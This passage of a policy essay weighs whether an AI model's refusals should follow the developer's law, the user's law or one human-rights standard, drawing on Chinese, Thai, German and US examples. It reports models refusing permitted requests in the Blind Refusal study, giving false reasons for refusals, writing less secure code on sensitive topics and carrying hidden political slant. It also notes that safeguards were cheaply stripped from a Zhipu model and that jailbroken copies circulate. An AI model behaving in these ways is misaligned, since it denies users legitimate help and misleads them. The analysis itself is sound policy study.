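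The order does not contain the word "values", but the U.S. Department of Commerce used it later, when it invited proposals between 1 April and 30 June 2026. In its press release, *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), the department hoped that the world's next AI infrastructure would rest on "American technology, standards, and values". Under the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, US government representatives will present the designated packages themselves. The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). By mid-November the department had chosen a first group of 33 packages and planned to take applications for specific foreign sales from 30 November, according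 to *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026) from the Chinese newswire 财联社.

The order does not specify what a developer's model should refuse in the buyer's country, or state that American speech law applies there. Washington seems to want American habits of free speech to spread with the models, but it has not made that a rule. There is also less law to export, because American law requires a developer to refuse very little, so the refusals in an American model are mostly the company's own decisions. Even the federal review of new frontier models is meant to be voluntary, and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that open-weight models from US companies are exempt from it.

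If the developer in the running example were American, its home law would let it train a model that answered all three requests in Germany and Thailand as well as in Ohio. The German government might then object to a missing restriction as strongly as an American objects to a Chinese restriction.

### The FTC chairman's warning

On 21 August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, wrote to 13 technology companies. The recipients included Apple, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, according to TechRadar's *FTC calls on big tech to resist UK and EU demands* (2025). Ferguson objected mainly to the EU's Digital Services Act and two British laws. The sample letter published by the FTC concerns online platforms and encryption, and does not mention AI models.

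Ferguson worried that companies would simplify compliance by adopting one worldwide policy, and so censor Americans even where the foreign law didn't require it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Ferguson argued that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign power can be deceptive because they don't expect it, and that failing to disclose the reason prominently makes matters worse. He added that applying foreign legal requirements to consumers outside the foreign jurisdiction "might be an unfair practice."

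The letter is a chairman's warning, not a binding rule, and IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column published by an association of privacy professionals, describes its legal theories as novel. For an American company serving Americans, the developer's home law and the law of the place of use are the same, so the letter doesn't favour either view. If a Chinese model used in Ohio had been trained to meet Chinese requirements, Ferguson's reasoning would count against leaving those restrictions in place for American consumers. Ferguson did not apply the argument to models, but together with the export programme it suggests a preference for American rules rather than for home law as such.

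In July 2026 the FTC published a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which applies the ban on deception to companies that market AI systems. The theory, as Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains it, is that people expect a model to aim at accurate and objective answers, so a company that deliberately steers it towards an undisclosed goal may be deceiving them. Ordinary errors generally don't count as deception. A company can reduce its risk by disclosing the steering, but not in the fine print.

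In announcing the draft, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI act and no foreign law. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, complained that foreign influence had been left out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and other civil-liberties groups want the FTC to withdraw the draft. They argue in their comment (EFF, 2026) that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC a judge of which AI outputs are accurate enough. Comments closed on 31 July, and at the end of August the official record still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date.

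### Users who had no say

The main objection to the home-law view is that people abroad have not consented to the developer's law. Germans who dislike their country's law on Holocaust denial can campaign and vote to change it. Ugandans have no vote on Chinese or American law, and neither government has much reason to consider their interests when writing it. The problem is smaller between EU members under the country-of-origin principle, because every government helps make the common rules.

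Users abroad often can't see the rules either. A flat refusal shows that something is missing, but soft censorship produces a fluent answer with the deaths left out, and a reader who doesn't already know about them has no reason to look further. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot whose makers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 for local languages. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that the chatbot echoed Beijing's preferred accounts of China and also softened criticism of Uganda's government. It is hard to tell how much of that softening came from Qwen and how much from the local training, and a user in Kampala would have no way to find out.

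Defenders of home law can answer that nobody has to run a foreign model, whereas a national speech law binds everyone in the country. Meinhardt and colleagues note that the licences for Alibaba's Qwen3 and DeepSeek's R1 let anyone modify and redistribute the models. A deployer knows where the model came from and can retrain it, and researchers have had some success in removing built-in restrictions.

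This is a fair reply to a deployer with engineers and a budget, but the choice of home laws is narrow. On a December 2025 leaderboard that Meinhardt and colleagues reproduce, 23 of the 25 highest-scoring open-weight models were Chinese, one was French and one American. A deployer who wanted one of the best could choose among five Chinese companies and still get the same home law. Cost narrows the choice further in poorer countries. Deployers also don't always use their freedom to modify a model. Wang cites a study of companies that deployed a DeepSeek model outside China. Some tried to remove the bias, not always successfully, and others didn't try.

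The reply fails for someone who uses a finished product without knowing which model is inside. For example, a pupil whose school provides a homework tutor under the school's own brand has never seen a licence and can't retrain the model without its weights. Such products may well contain a foreign model. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on Hugging Face were based on Chinese models, and Singapore's national AI programme has chosen Qwen3 as the base for its flagship model.

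The licences seldom help the pupil. The usual permissive ones require anyone who passes on the model's files to keep the original notices, but a deployer who only lets the public chat with the model passes on no files. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K2 also requires attribution in commercial products, but only above a threshold of 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue, which a school tutor is unlikely to reach.

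Disclosure would solve part of this problem. The think tank proposed to the FTC that an AI tool should tell users when an answer relies heavily on sources from an adversarial government. That would not reveal a refusal or an omission, so a label naming the model and its developer's country would be more useful here. An adult who saw the label could choose another chatbot, but the pupil would still have to use the one the school chose.

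## The case for the law of the place of use

On the place-of-use view, a model's answers should follow the law of the country where the user is. A student in Munich gets answers that comply with German law, whether the developer is in Hangzhou, Paris or California. This avoids the main objection to applying the developer's home law, that users abroad have no say in it. Where their country allows it, people can at least challenge its speech law in court or vote out the government that passed it.

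The view also places the duty on the deployer, who knows more than the developer about who is using the model and why. A Chinese company that posts weights online doesn't know that a school in Munich has downloaded them. The school knows how old its pupils are, and that a question about Nazi propaganda probably comes from a history lesson. A German court can also enforce a judgment against the school, which has a building and a bank account in Munich, but it can do very little to a developer with no presence in Germany.

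In *Responsibility follows control* on dri.es, the founder of the website software Drupal defends the general principle that the developer, the distribution platform, the people who build products and the users should each answer for the choices they control. Someone who uses Drupal's free code to run a fraudulent website is responsible for the site, while the Drupal project is responsible for handling security flaws in the code.

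The essay is about harm from AI in general, not speech law, but the principle also applies to built-in restrictions. The deployer controls what its service shows to a user in Germany, so it should answer for breaches of German law. But the developer, because it controls the training, should answer for refusals that the deployer never asked for and may be unable to remove.

Local control also makes it easier to keep up with changes in the law. When Germany abolished its special offence of insulting foreign heads of state, a deployer could have deleted the matching rule from its filter the same day. Existing copies of a model trained to refuse such insults would have kept refusing them.

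### Local filters or adaptive weights

There are two ways to put the view into practice. In the local-filter version, developers leave national speech rules out of the weights, and each deployer adds filters or system instructions for the countries it serves. The developer can still train the model not to explain how to make a nerve agent, because that refusal is for safety and doesn't depend on any one country's speech law. Safety rules and speech rules aren't always easy to separate, since Chinese regulators count political censorship as safety. Leaving out speech rules also wouldn't make the weights neutral, since they could still carry a slant from the training data.

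A practical argument for the local-filter version is that a filter can block an answer the model would have given but can't supply one the model won't write. If the weights prevent the model from discussing 1989, a filter in Germany can't restore the answer. Permissive weights can therefore serve countries with very different laws, whereas restrictive weights suit only countries that want the restriction or don't mind it.

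In the adaptive-weights version, the developer trains the model to answer differently in different countries, based on information from the deployer or inferences about the user. This jurisdiction-conditional behaviour would give some protection even where a deployer adds no filter.

One existing product behaves a little like this. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslims in Southeast Asia, runs on DeepSeek's V3 model and has location settings for Malaysian, Indonesian and international audiences. Colville, Yang and colleagues found in *Guided Intelligence*, a study with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, that its answers also changed with the language of the question. When they asked about Malaysia's and Indonesia's stance on LGBT rights, the answer in English emphasised the suffering of LGBT people, while the answers in Malay and Indonesian urged LGBT people to turn to Allah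 and reform themselves. Its answer about who owned a piece of disputed territory also depended on the language. NurAI's makers have not published its weights, so it is unclear how much of this variation comes from the weights and how much from the serving layer. Language is also a poor guide to jurisdiction, because a Malay speaker in London is under English law.

With adaptive weights, the developer would also have to learn every country's speech law before release, a problem the home-law view avoids. The weights would reflect those laws only as they stood at release, and users could lie about their country. These problems remain even if training can make the behaviour reliable, so the local-filter version is the stronger of the two.

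### The running example with local filters

Suppose the Chinese developer in the running example accepts the local-filter version. It keeps the weights that run its Chinese service private and publishes a second version trained without the political restrictions, along with a description of which subjects the model will and won't answer questions about.

After the American company downloads the weights, it works out which country each user is in, perhaps from the network address and account details, and applies a filter for that country. It needs legal advice on German and Thai speech law, and someone has to revise the filters when the law changes.

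The German user gets a factual account of the killings of June 1989, because no German rule forbids it. The user also gets the satire of the Thai king, as long as it complies with Germany's general insult law. The filter blocks the request for a text denying the Holocaust. A more careful company might ask what the text is for and give a teacher a short sample with commentary, which German law may allow.

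The Thai user gets the same account of 1989. Thailand has no specific ban on Holocaust denial, so the filter lets that text through unless the company's own policy forbids it. The filter blocks the satire of the king and can display a notice that Thai law is the reason, so the user at least knows who withheld the answer.

If the Thai user then flies to Berlin, the website applies the German filter and allows the satire. Thailand might still treat the request as an offence, because its criminal code extends Article 112 to acts abroad. A consistent supporter of place-of-use law would say Thailand should drop its claim to jurisdiction over such acts.

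The example also shows a weakness in the argument that users' courts can reach the deployer. This deployer is in the United States, where the First Amendment generally protects all three texts. If it has no staff or property in Thailand, the Thai authorities can do little except block the website. They would have far more power over a company in Bangkok that ran its own copy. Still, the American company can decline to serve a country whose law it hasn't studied, which the developer can't do once the weights are public.

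### European tests of Chinese models

Several importing states have started to examine what foreign models tell their residents. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service did so in its annual security report, released on 10 February 2026. According to the service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, DeepSeek was fairly neutral about Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991 but became more evasive as the questions approached the present. When asked in Chinese and English about a Chinese ambassador's 2023 remark that former Soviet republics have no effective status under international law, it avoided the questions, often by declining to answer. When asked whether Estonia's foreign ministry had ever criticised China, DeepSeek described good relations and mentioned no criticism.

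The service also asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine without mentioning China, yet about 80% of DeepSeek's answer was China's official talking points. DeepSeek gave a vague account of the killings of civilians in Bucha, and when the testers asked directly whether Russia had committed crimes there, it replied that it could not answer.

These examples are telling, but they can't show what an Estonian deployer running its own copy would get, because the service does not specify whether it tested DeepSeek's own app or downloaded weights. It also doesn't say how many questions it asked in total. The non-profit Policy Genome found less distortion in English when it put seven questions about the war to six models, according to an overview by the researcher Sarah Cook for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). DeepSeek's English and Ukrainian answers were largely accurate, while several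 of its Russian answers endorsed the Kremlin's talking points or added misleading details.

The Swedish-funded study, by Colville and colleagues for the China Media Project, is broader. They tested models from ten companies in several languages, including both Chinese originals and models that companies elsewhere had built on them. They looked for soft censorship and official slogans as well as refusals, and found that none of the ten companies' models was completely free of what Chinese officials call "guidance" of public opinion. The study is qualitative, and they acknowledge that the full extent of the slant is hard to measure because answers vary so much with wording and language.

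One of its comparisons bears directly on what a deployer can do. Colville and colleagues put the same questions to two forms of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI: the published weights, run on Hugging Face without internet access, and the chatbot on Moonshot's international website, which could search the web. The published weights kept closely to the Chinese government's positions on Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The chatbot gave balanced answers on some of these subjects and drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. On others it began to answer from international material, then stopped and displayed a refusal. Colville and colleagues connect these refusals to a filter that Moonshot had registered with the Chinese authorities.

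A serving layer can apparently loosen a model's answers as well as block them, if it gives the model better sources. The authors think web access is the likely explanation, though Moonshot had also given the website's version extra training. The website's answers still showed some slant. When asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, it listed the same study tour of southern Xinjiang, run by two universities in China, first in all six trials.

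Deployers in other countries had mixed success. The Japanese company Abeja, which has received 100 million yen in government grants to develop AI models, built one on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. One of its answers about human rights in Xinjiang described the model as Alibaba Cloud's and as inclined to support the Chinese government's official position. Colville and colleagues conclude that the deployer alone has to remove such slants, and that most lack the time, money and knowledge of China to do so. This is a difficulty for the place-of-use view, because the school in Munich may know German law and its own pupils well and still not notice that an answer about Xinjiang repeats the Chinese government's position.

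Their remedies would help deployers and users with this. They want the EU to require deployers to disclose which model a product is built on, and they suggest using the EU's free computing resources to retrain Chinese models and learn which methods work best. They also warn that the EU's AI Act may discourage retraining, because a deployer that substantially changes a model can take on a provider's heavier duties.

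A narrow place-of-use rule would not solve Estonia's problem. DeepSeek broke no obvious Estonian rule by leaving out the ambassador's remark, since speech laws rarely require complete answers. The Estonian and Swedish-funded findings support keeping foreign speech rules out of the weights, but they give much less support to the idea that complying with local law is enough, unless that law also requires disclosure.

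### American purchasing limits

The United States has gone further than Estonia, mainly for security reasons. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to ban Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. According to *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese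 AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the ban would also cover federal systems and have a narrow waiver process.

Political slant is a small part of the chairmen's case. In the foreword, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) posted with the report, they write that a company adopting a model also brings in the priorities and assumptions of the model's developers. They also compare Chinese models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later paid billions to remove from American networks. They fear that companies will come to depend on cheap Chinese models whose terms then get worse, and that hackers will use the most capable ones. Finally, they accuse Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs.

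Slant and security need different remedies. The Estonian service worries that people's questions to DeepSeek help to train Chinese AI. A company can avoid that risk by running the weights on its own machines instead of using DeepSeek's service. Running the model locally doesn't remove slant. Retraining might, but the company would still depend on the developer's next release. Airbnb's assistant, which runs on a customised Qwen model, handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny, and presumably few of them concern Tiananmen. The two worries overlap in one finding the report cites, that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics.

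A bar based on the developer's country is a poor tool against slant, because it would exclude a Chinese model that answered every political question fairly and do nothing about an American model that didn't. It makes more sense as a response to dependence and espionage, as does an October 2026 order by the Department of Homeland Security that banned DeepSeek from civilian agencies' systems. Moolenaar welcomed the order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), where he accused the Chinese Communist Party of using DeepSeek to spy, steal and get round export controls on chips, but did not mention censorship.

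The report's recommendations are not law, and the binding limits so far apply mostly to the government's own use. Sharma (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that every restriction Congress has enacted works through government purchasing, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful. A government that decides what its own agencies and contractors may run acts much like any other careful deployer and leaves private users free to choose. The Trump administration has also considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Disclosure would be closer to the remedy Colville and colleagues propose for Europe.

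Poorer importing states often see the same models as a way to gain control. Sharma quotes a description of Chinese open-weight models in Malaysia as "something you can control", because a country can run the files on its own machines and keep them for good. Southeast Asian projects have mixed American and Chinese base models to avoid relying on either country. Sharma warns that control over one set of weights doesn't give a country the next set, or the chips and cloud services around them.

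### Copies that nobody filters

Local filters work only if a deployer installs them. A man in Leipzig who runs the weights on his own computer is both deployer and user, and he is unlikely to install a filter that restricts his own use. If the model has no built-in restrictions based on German speech law, he can use it to generate unlimited Holocaust denial.

German law still applies to him once he posts a text, though, and the police can pursue him as they would if he had written it by hand. Germany does lose the chance to stop him from writing the text, but it couldn't have stopped him from writing it on a typewriter either. A model does make the writing faster and cheaper, so the police may have more such posts to deal with.

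Putting the rule in the weights wouldn't reliably stop the man in Leipzig anyway. The House chairmen report that anyone can strip the safeguards from a leading model by the Chinese company Zhipu for a few thousand dollars in computing. Bot Mutiny gives the report's figures, which are an estimated cost of $4,400 and a drop in the model's refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. He needn't pay for this himself, because other people publish altered copies. Colville and colleagues found that the second most downloaded model built on one popular version of Qwen2.5 was a "jailbroken" one, whose maker disclaimed responsibility for any harm.

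A built-in refusal would still stop people who don't want the text enough to look for another copy. It would also help with content that is dangerous before anyone publishes it, such as instructions for a nerve agent. That danger is a good reason to leave safety training in the weights, but a much weaker reason to add restrictions based on public speech laws, because the harm those laws address comes mainly from publication.

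### Repressive laws

The place-of-use view applies each country's law, including laws that most democracies would call repressive. It would require a deployer in Bangkok to help enforce Article 112. Models already serve local political interests in some places. Colville and colleagues mention Indian companies whose DeepSeek-based models refused questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. They also tested a model that a university in the United Arab Emirates had built on Qwen2.5. When asked about abuses by the UAE in prisons in Yemen, it gave the facts in English but called the same information unreliable in Arabic. Colville and colleagues don't show that any law required these answers, but the technology already exists for a government that wants to require them.

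Defenders of place-of-use law reply that a state may bind its own residents but not those of other states. A Thai filter that enforces Thailand's ban withholds the satire only from people in Thailand, whereas everyone loses it if a developer trains the ban into the weights. The same principle counts against applying China's restrictions on accounts of 1989 to a user in Ohio, and against Thailand's claim to punish foreigners abroad for insulting its king. It also limits democracies. Germany can require a filter for users in Germany but can't ask a developer to remove Holocaust-denial texts from answers to Americans.

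Home law would also do little for the Thai user. The company in Bangkok has to obey Article 112 whatever the developer's country permits, because the Thai police can search its office. If an American developer published an open-weight model that writes the satire, the company would still have to block it.

This reply shows that place-of-use law keeps repression from spreading, but not that the repression is justified. The best argument for place-of-use law, that people can change their own country's law, is weak where criticising the monarchy can lead to prison. Anyone who thinks the Thai user has a right to the satire needs a standard above national law, such as international human rights law.

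Local filters leave the unfiltered weights available, so a dissident in Bangkok can run a copy at home and write satire about the king, at some legal risk. Access to those weights also lets a man in Leipzig write Holocaust denial on his own computer. Adaptive weights would apply the Thai rule to the dissident's private copy too, unless the dissident managed to give a false location or remove the rule.

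## The case for one standard in every country

On the one-standard view, all developers train their models to refuse the same requests, whatever country the developer or the user is in. The home-law view also gives each model a single set of rules, but takes them from the law of the developer's country, so a Chinese, a French and an American model would each have a different set.

The standard could come from the strictest law in any country, from international human rights law, or from a short list of things that nearly every country forbids. These sources would produce very different models.

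### Obeying the strictest law everywhere

In the strictest-law version of a single standard, a model refuses whatever any country bans, which protects the people who run it. A small charity with a chatbot in thirty countries can't afford legal advice in all of them, but it would hardly need any with such a model, because a refusal seldom breaks a speech law. The restrictions also work in copies that run without a separate filter, at least until someone retrains them. Governments would have little reason to block the model over speech.

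The drawback of making one model obey every country's bans is that the bans add up. Suppose that four countries each bar 5% of the requests people make, and that no request is barred by more than one country. A model that obeys all four countries then refuses 20% of requests from all users.

Overlap between the countries' lists lowers the share of requests the model refuses. If 20 of each country's 50 banned requests are the same in all four, the model refuses those 20 plus another 30 for each country, for a total of 140, or 14%. If the four lists were identical, it would refuse only 5%. If each list were an independent random selection, it would refuse 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%.

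Even at a 14% refusal rate, a user in any of the four countries loses 140 answers, though local law bars only 50 of them and allows the other 90. Adding six countries with the same pattern of shared and separate bans would raise the refusal rate to 32%.

These averages also hide who loses most. Someone who wants recipes would barely notice, while a historian of modern monarchies might find the model useless. Trained refusals tend to spill over onto harmless requests as well. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, cite a test of 32 leading models by Cui and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.89 between a model's safety score and how often it refused harmless requests. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.)

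The political objection is more serious. Any government could block an answer worldwide by passing a law, but none could restore one, so the most repressive states would have the most influence over the standard.

Models may already lean this way without anyone having chosen it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found ten commercial models more than twice as likely to refuse to write criticism of governments that punish it, although the researchers asked from Australia. The Board, a panel of experts that rules on Meta's content decisions, judges them by international human rights law, the second possible source for a worldwide standard.

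### Article 19 and its three-part test

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it, protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds regardless of frontiers". Because the right covers receiving information as well as speaking, it can apply to someone who only wants to read about the 1989 killings in Beijing.

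A state may restrict expression only if the restriction passes a three-part test. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) sets out how the committee of experts that monitors the treaty understands it:

1. The law must provide for the restriction. It has to be public and precise enough for people to know what it forbids, and it can't give officials unlimited discretion.
2. The restriction must serve one of the aims that Article 19 lists, which are the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
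3. The restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The state has to choose the least intrusive measure that would work, and show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat.

Article 20 of the Covenant goes further and requires states to prohibit some speech, including advocacy of racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence.

The test is meant for states, but a developer could use it to decide which national bans to build into a model's weights. An official history that leaves out the dead of 1989 would fail the test. The UN Human Rights Committee considers it incompatible with Article 19 to use security laws to withhold information of legitimate public interest that does not harm national security.

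A ban can also pass the test in its own country and still fail as a built-in restriction. Suppose Germany's ban on some form of speech is necessary in Germany. Training the refusal into every copy would also make the model refuse users in Ohio, and a filter for German users would be less intrusive. A refusal that the developer has never announced would also have trouble meeting the first part of the test, since users can't look up the rule. A developer who took Article 19 seriously would therefore often publish fairly permissive weights and leave the remaining restrictions to local filters. The disagreement with the place-of-use view is mostly about laws that fail the test, such as Thailand's Article 112.

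### Conflicting demands on companies

The United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, state that businesses of every size should respect internationally recognised human rights, including those in the Covenant, wherever they operate. This responsibility goes beyond obeying national law.

Under Principle 23, a company should comply with all applicable laws and, when it faces conflicting requirements, "seek ways to honour" the principles of human rights. The official commentary accepts that a country's circumstances can make it impossible to respect human rights fully, in which case the company should respect them as far as it can and be able to show what it did. BIICL, a British institute for international and comparative law, lists some of the options: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying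 compliance, "responsible non-compliance", and leaving the country.

A Chinese developer could comply differently by publishing a less restricted version for users abroad. A deployer in Bangkok has fewer options because it has to block satire of the king or risk prosecution, but it can keep the filter narrow enough for the model to still explain Article 112.

Under the Guiding Principles, companies should also carry out due diligence by assessing their effects on human rights, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked, and reporting on it. According to the commentary, this should begin as early as possible in a new activity. Under Principle 24, a company that can't deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that a delay would make impossible to remedy. Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer has good reason to look for unwanted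 speech restrictions before release.

### The Oversight Board's recommendations

In its July 2026 report, the Oversight Board applies these principles to AI companies. It recommends that they disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect a model's output, at every stage from training to use after release, and that they publish a policy on government demands that conflict with human rights law.

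Users should get a clear notice when legal restrictions, company policy or government pressure, formal or informal, have caused a model to refuse a request or influenced its answer. The notice should identify the country and the restriction. The Board also recommends due diligence at every stage, from choosing the training data to designing the final safeguards, so that companies find and correct restrictive speech rules that a model has picked up unintentionally. Companies should use standard documents, such as model cards, to explain their approach to the businesses and governments that build on their models.

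A developer of open weights could follow most of this advice before release, though a Chinese developer may well not be free to publish what officials asked of it. Notifying users is harder. Meta already tells people when it has removed a post because of a government request, but Meta knows why it removed the post, whereas a model's explanation of its own refusal is unreliable. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes refused to write a protest flyer about Xi Jinping on the ground that it didn't criticise world leaders, yet it wrote every flyer the Board requested about Donald Trump. A model trained to state the legal reason for its refusals could therefore give users confident but wrong notices.

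If the developer's documentation lists the restricted subjects, a deployer could use it to write better notices, but soft censorship would still be hard to flag.

Due diligence may matter more than disclosing government requests. Suzor, a member of the Board, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that nobody knows exactly why the models behaved as they did, and that inadequate due diligence could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship. If a model learned from its training data to avoid criticising the Thai king, the developer could truthfully report that no government had asked for anything, and only testing would reveal the restriction.

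### Insults to a king

Thailand's Article 112 probably passes the first part of the test because it is a published statute, although "insult" is vague and leaves prosecutors much discretion. For the second part, the government could cite the king's reputation or national security.

Article 112, which carries three to fifteen years in prison, fails the third part of the test. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that insulting a public figure isn't enough to justify a penalty, and that heads of state are legitimately open to criticism. It also opposes heavier penalties based solely on who was insulted, and considers prison never appropriate for defamation. In its comment, the Committee expresses "concern" about lèse-majesté laws, whereas the Oversight Board states that laws penalising criticism of authority are incompatible with the Covenant. Under either wording, a sentence of that length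 for a satirical poem seems hard to justify.

A developer following human rights law would therefore train its model to write the satire. It would do the same for the insulting poem about Turkey's president, in line with the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Vedat Şorli*.

### Holocaust denial

Human rights bodies have agreed much less about Holocaust denial. Robert Faurisson, a French academic, told a magazine in 1990 that the gas chambers were a "myth", and a French court convicted him under the Gayssot Act. He complained to the Human Rights Committee, which decided in 1996 that France had not violated Article 19. It found that the restriction protected the Jewish community's right to live free from fear of an atmosphere of antisemitism. It accepted that the restriction was necessary because the French government argued that denial was the main vehicle for antisemitism, and nothing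 in the material before the Committee undermined that argument.

The decision was narrower than it looks. The Committee warned that the Gayssot Act could lead to violations in other circumstances, and one member worried that courts might read the ban on "contesting" Nazi crimes too loosely. Eight of the eighteen members added separate opinions (De Baets, 2015, *De zaak-Faurisson*).

Fifteen years later, in its general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee took a stricter position on such laws. It said that laws penalising opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the Covenant, which does not permit a general ban on mistaken interpretations of the past. A state can still restrict denial if the particular restriction passes the three-part test, or if the denial is incitement under Article 20. The two positions are compatible if a state punishes denial only as an attack on Jews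 and not as an error about history, but a statute that punishes all denial doesn't make that distinction.

The European Court of Human Rights gives Holocaust denial less protection. Its *Case of Pastörs v. Germany* (2019) concerned Udo Pastörs, a far-right politician who spoke in a state parliament the day after a Holocaust memorial event in 2010 and called the event an imposition of "Auschwitz projections" on the German people. German courts gave him an eight-month suspended sentence. The European court unanimously rejected his free-speech complaint as manifestly ill-founded because he had intentionally stated untruths to defame Jews, according to its press release, *Holocaust denial is not protected by the European Convention on Human Rights* (2019). Voorhoof (2019), in *European Court of Human Rights*, describes a similar decision in the case of Richard Williamson, a British clergyman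 whose interview appeared on Swedish television and YouTube.

Companies have further latitude. The Oversight Board has ruled that Meta's worldwide ban on Holocaust denial is consistent with its human rights responsibilities. That ban covers posts that other people can see, whereas a model may be writing for a single reader. The Human Rights Committee says proportionality should take account of how people spread the expression, which favours giving the teacher in Hamburg an annotated sample while refusing to mass-produce denialist posts. A flat built-in refusal can't make that distinction. Two developers could follow human rights law in good faith and still train their models differently on this subject.

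### Treaties that bind states

One objection is that only states can join the Covenant, so it does not directly bind DeepSeek or Meta. The Oversight Board has called the Guiding Principles a "voluntary framework", and their commentary separates the responsibility to respect human rights from legal liability. Meta committed to the Principles in a 2021 corporate policy. A developer that has made no such commitment cannot be taken to court for ignoring them, and a group of volunteers who publish a model may not be a business.

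The UN Human Rights Committee does expect states to protect people from private acts that impair free expression, as far as the right can apply between private parties. A government could rely on this to require disclosure or due diligence. It would have a weaker case for ordering a developer to make a model write satire, because the Committee counts the freedom not to express an opinion as part of freedom of expression. The objection shows that a developer would usually be adopting Article 19 by choice, but it doesn't show that the choice would be a bad one.

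Another objection is that states read Article 19 differently. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has long put off ratifying it, and the United States ratified it with a reservation to Article 20. Terms such as "public order" and "morals" also leave governments a lot of room for interpretation. The Committee rejects the "margin of appreciation", the leeway that some courts allow national authorities, and says that limits based on morals can't come from a single tradition. But its general comments don't bind states, so a developer who follows them is choosing the Committee's reading over a government's.

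The Committee, the European court and the Oversight Board all protect harsh criticism of rulers, so a developer would have consistent guidance on the Thai satire. The developer would have to use its own judgement on Holocaust denial, because the three bodies disagree about it.

### Whether models recognise illegitimate rules

No developer can check every law in the world against Article 19 before releasing a model. Developers might hope to train a model to judge each rule itself, so that it refuses to help people break legitimate rules but helps them break rules that deserve no obedience. *Blind Refusal* tested how well current models distinguish the two kinds of rule.

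Pattison and colleagues invented 1,290 cases in which someone asks for help breaking a rule. In the control cases the rule was just, so a good model should refuse. In the rest, there was a strong reason not to enforce the rule: the authority had no right to make it, its content was indefensible, someone applied it unfairly, or the person had a justified exception. The rules came from 19 kinds of authority, ranging from national governments to landlords. A language model wrote the cases, and an automated check removed any in which a reasonable person could defend the rule. Human reviewers examined samples.

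They then put the cases to 18 model configurations from seven families. Another model, which wasn't told whose answers it was reading, judged whether each answer gave practical help. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 200.

The models refused or deflected 75.4% of the requests about rules that didn't deserve obedience. They helped with 24.6%, compared with 4.2% of the control cases, so they distinguished between the two to some extent. Even when a request didn't call for information that is dangerous in itself, the models declined 59.6% of the time. They helped most often when the authority was illegitimate, in 32.9% of cases. In one such case, a journalist living under authoritarian censorship asked for help, and one model gave useful advice while another refused.

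In 57.5% of the cases with a defective rule, the model discussed whether the rule deserved obedience but often still declined to help, so the failure wasn't mainly one of recognition. Greater willingness to help didn't solve the problem either. The GPT-5.4 models helped with at most 10.8% of the requests about defective rules. Grok-4 helped with 58.0% of them, but also with 33.5% of the control cases.

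The study is only indirect evidence about speech laws. Many of its cases involve employers, schools or housing associations, and helping someone evade a rule is different from writing a text that a rule forbids. The judge marked about 70% of the unhelpful answers as mentioning some separate harm, although Pattison and colleagues suspect that this figure is too high. The cases include only obvious injustices, so the study doesn't measure how models perform on disputed laws. If models do this badly when the injustice is obvious, a developer shouldn't rely on them to apply Article 19 unaided. It would do better to decide in advance which subjects to open up, train the model on those, and publish the list.

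### A small core of refusals

The small-core version avoids most of these judgements. The developer builds in refusals only for things that nearly every country forbids and that cause grave harm, such as child sexual abuse material and help with weapons that could kill large numbers of people. The deployer decides what else to restrict and can add filters for local law. A small-core model would answer all three requests in the running example, about 1989, the Holocaust and the Thai king.

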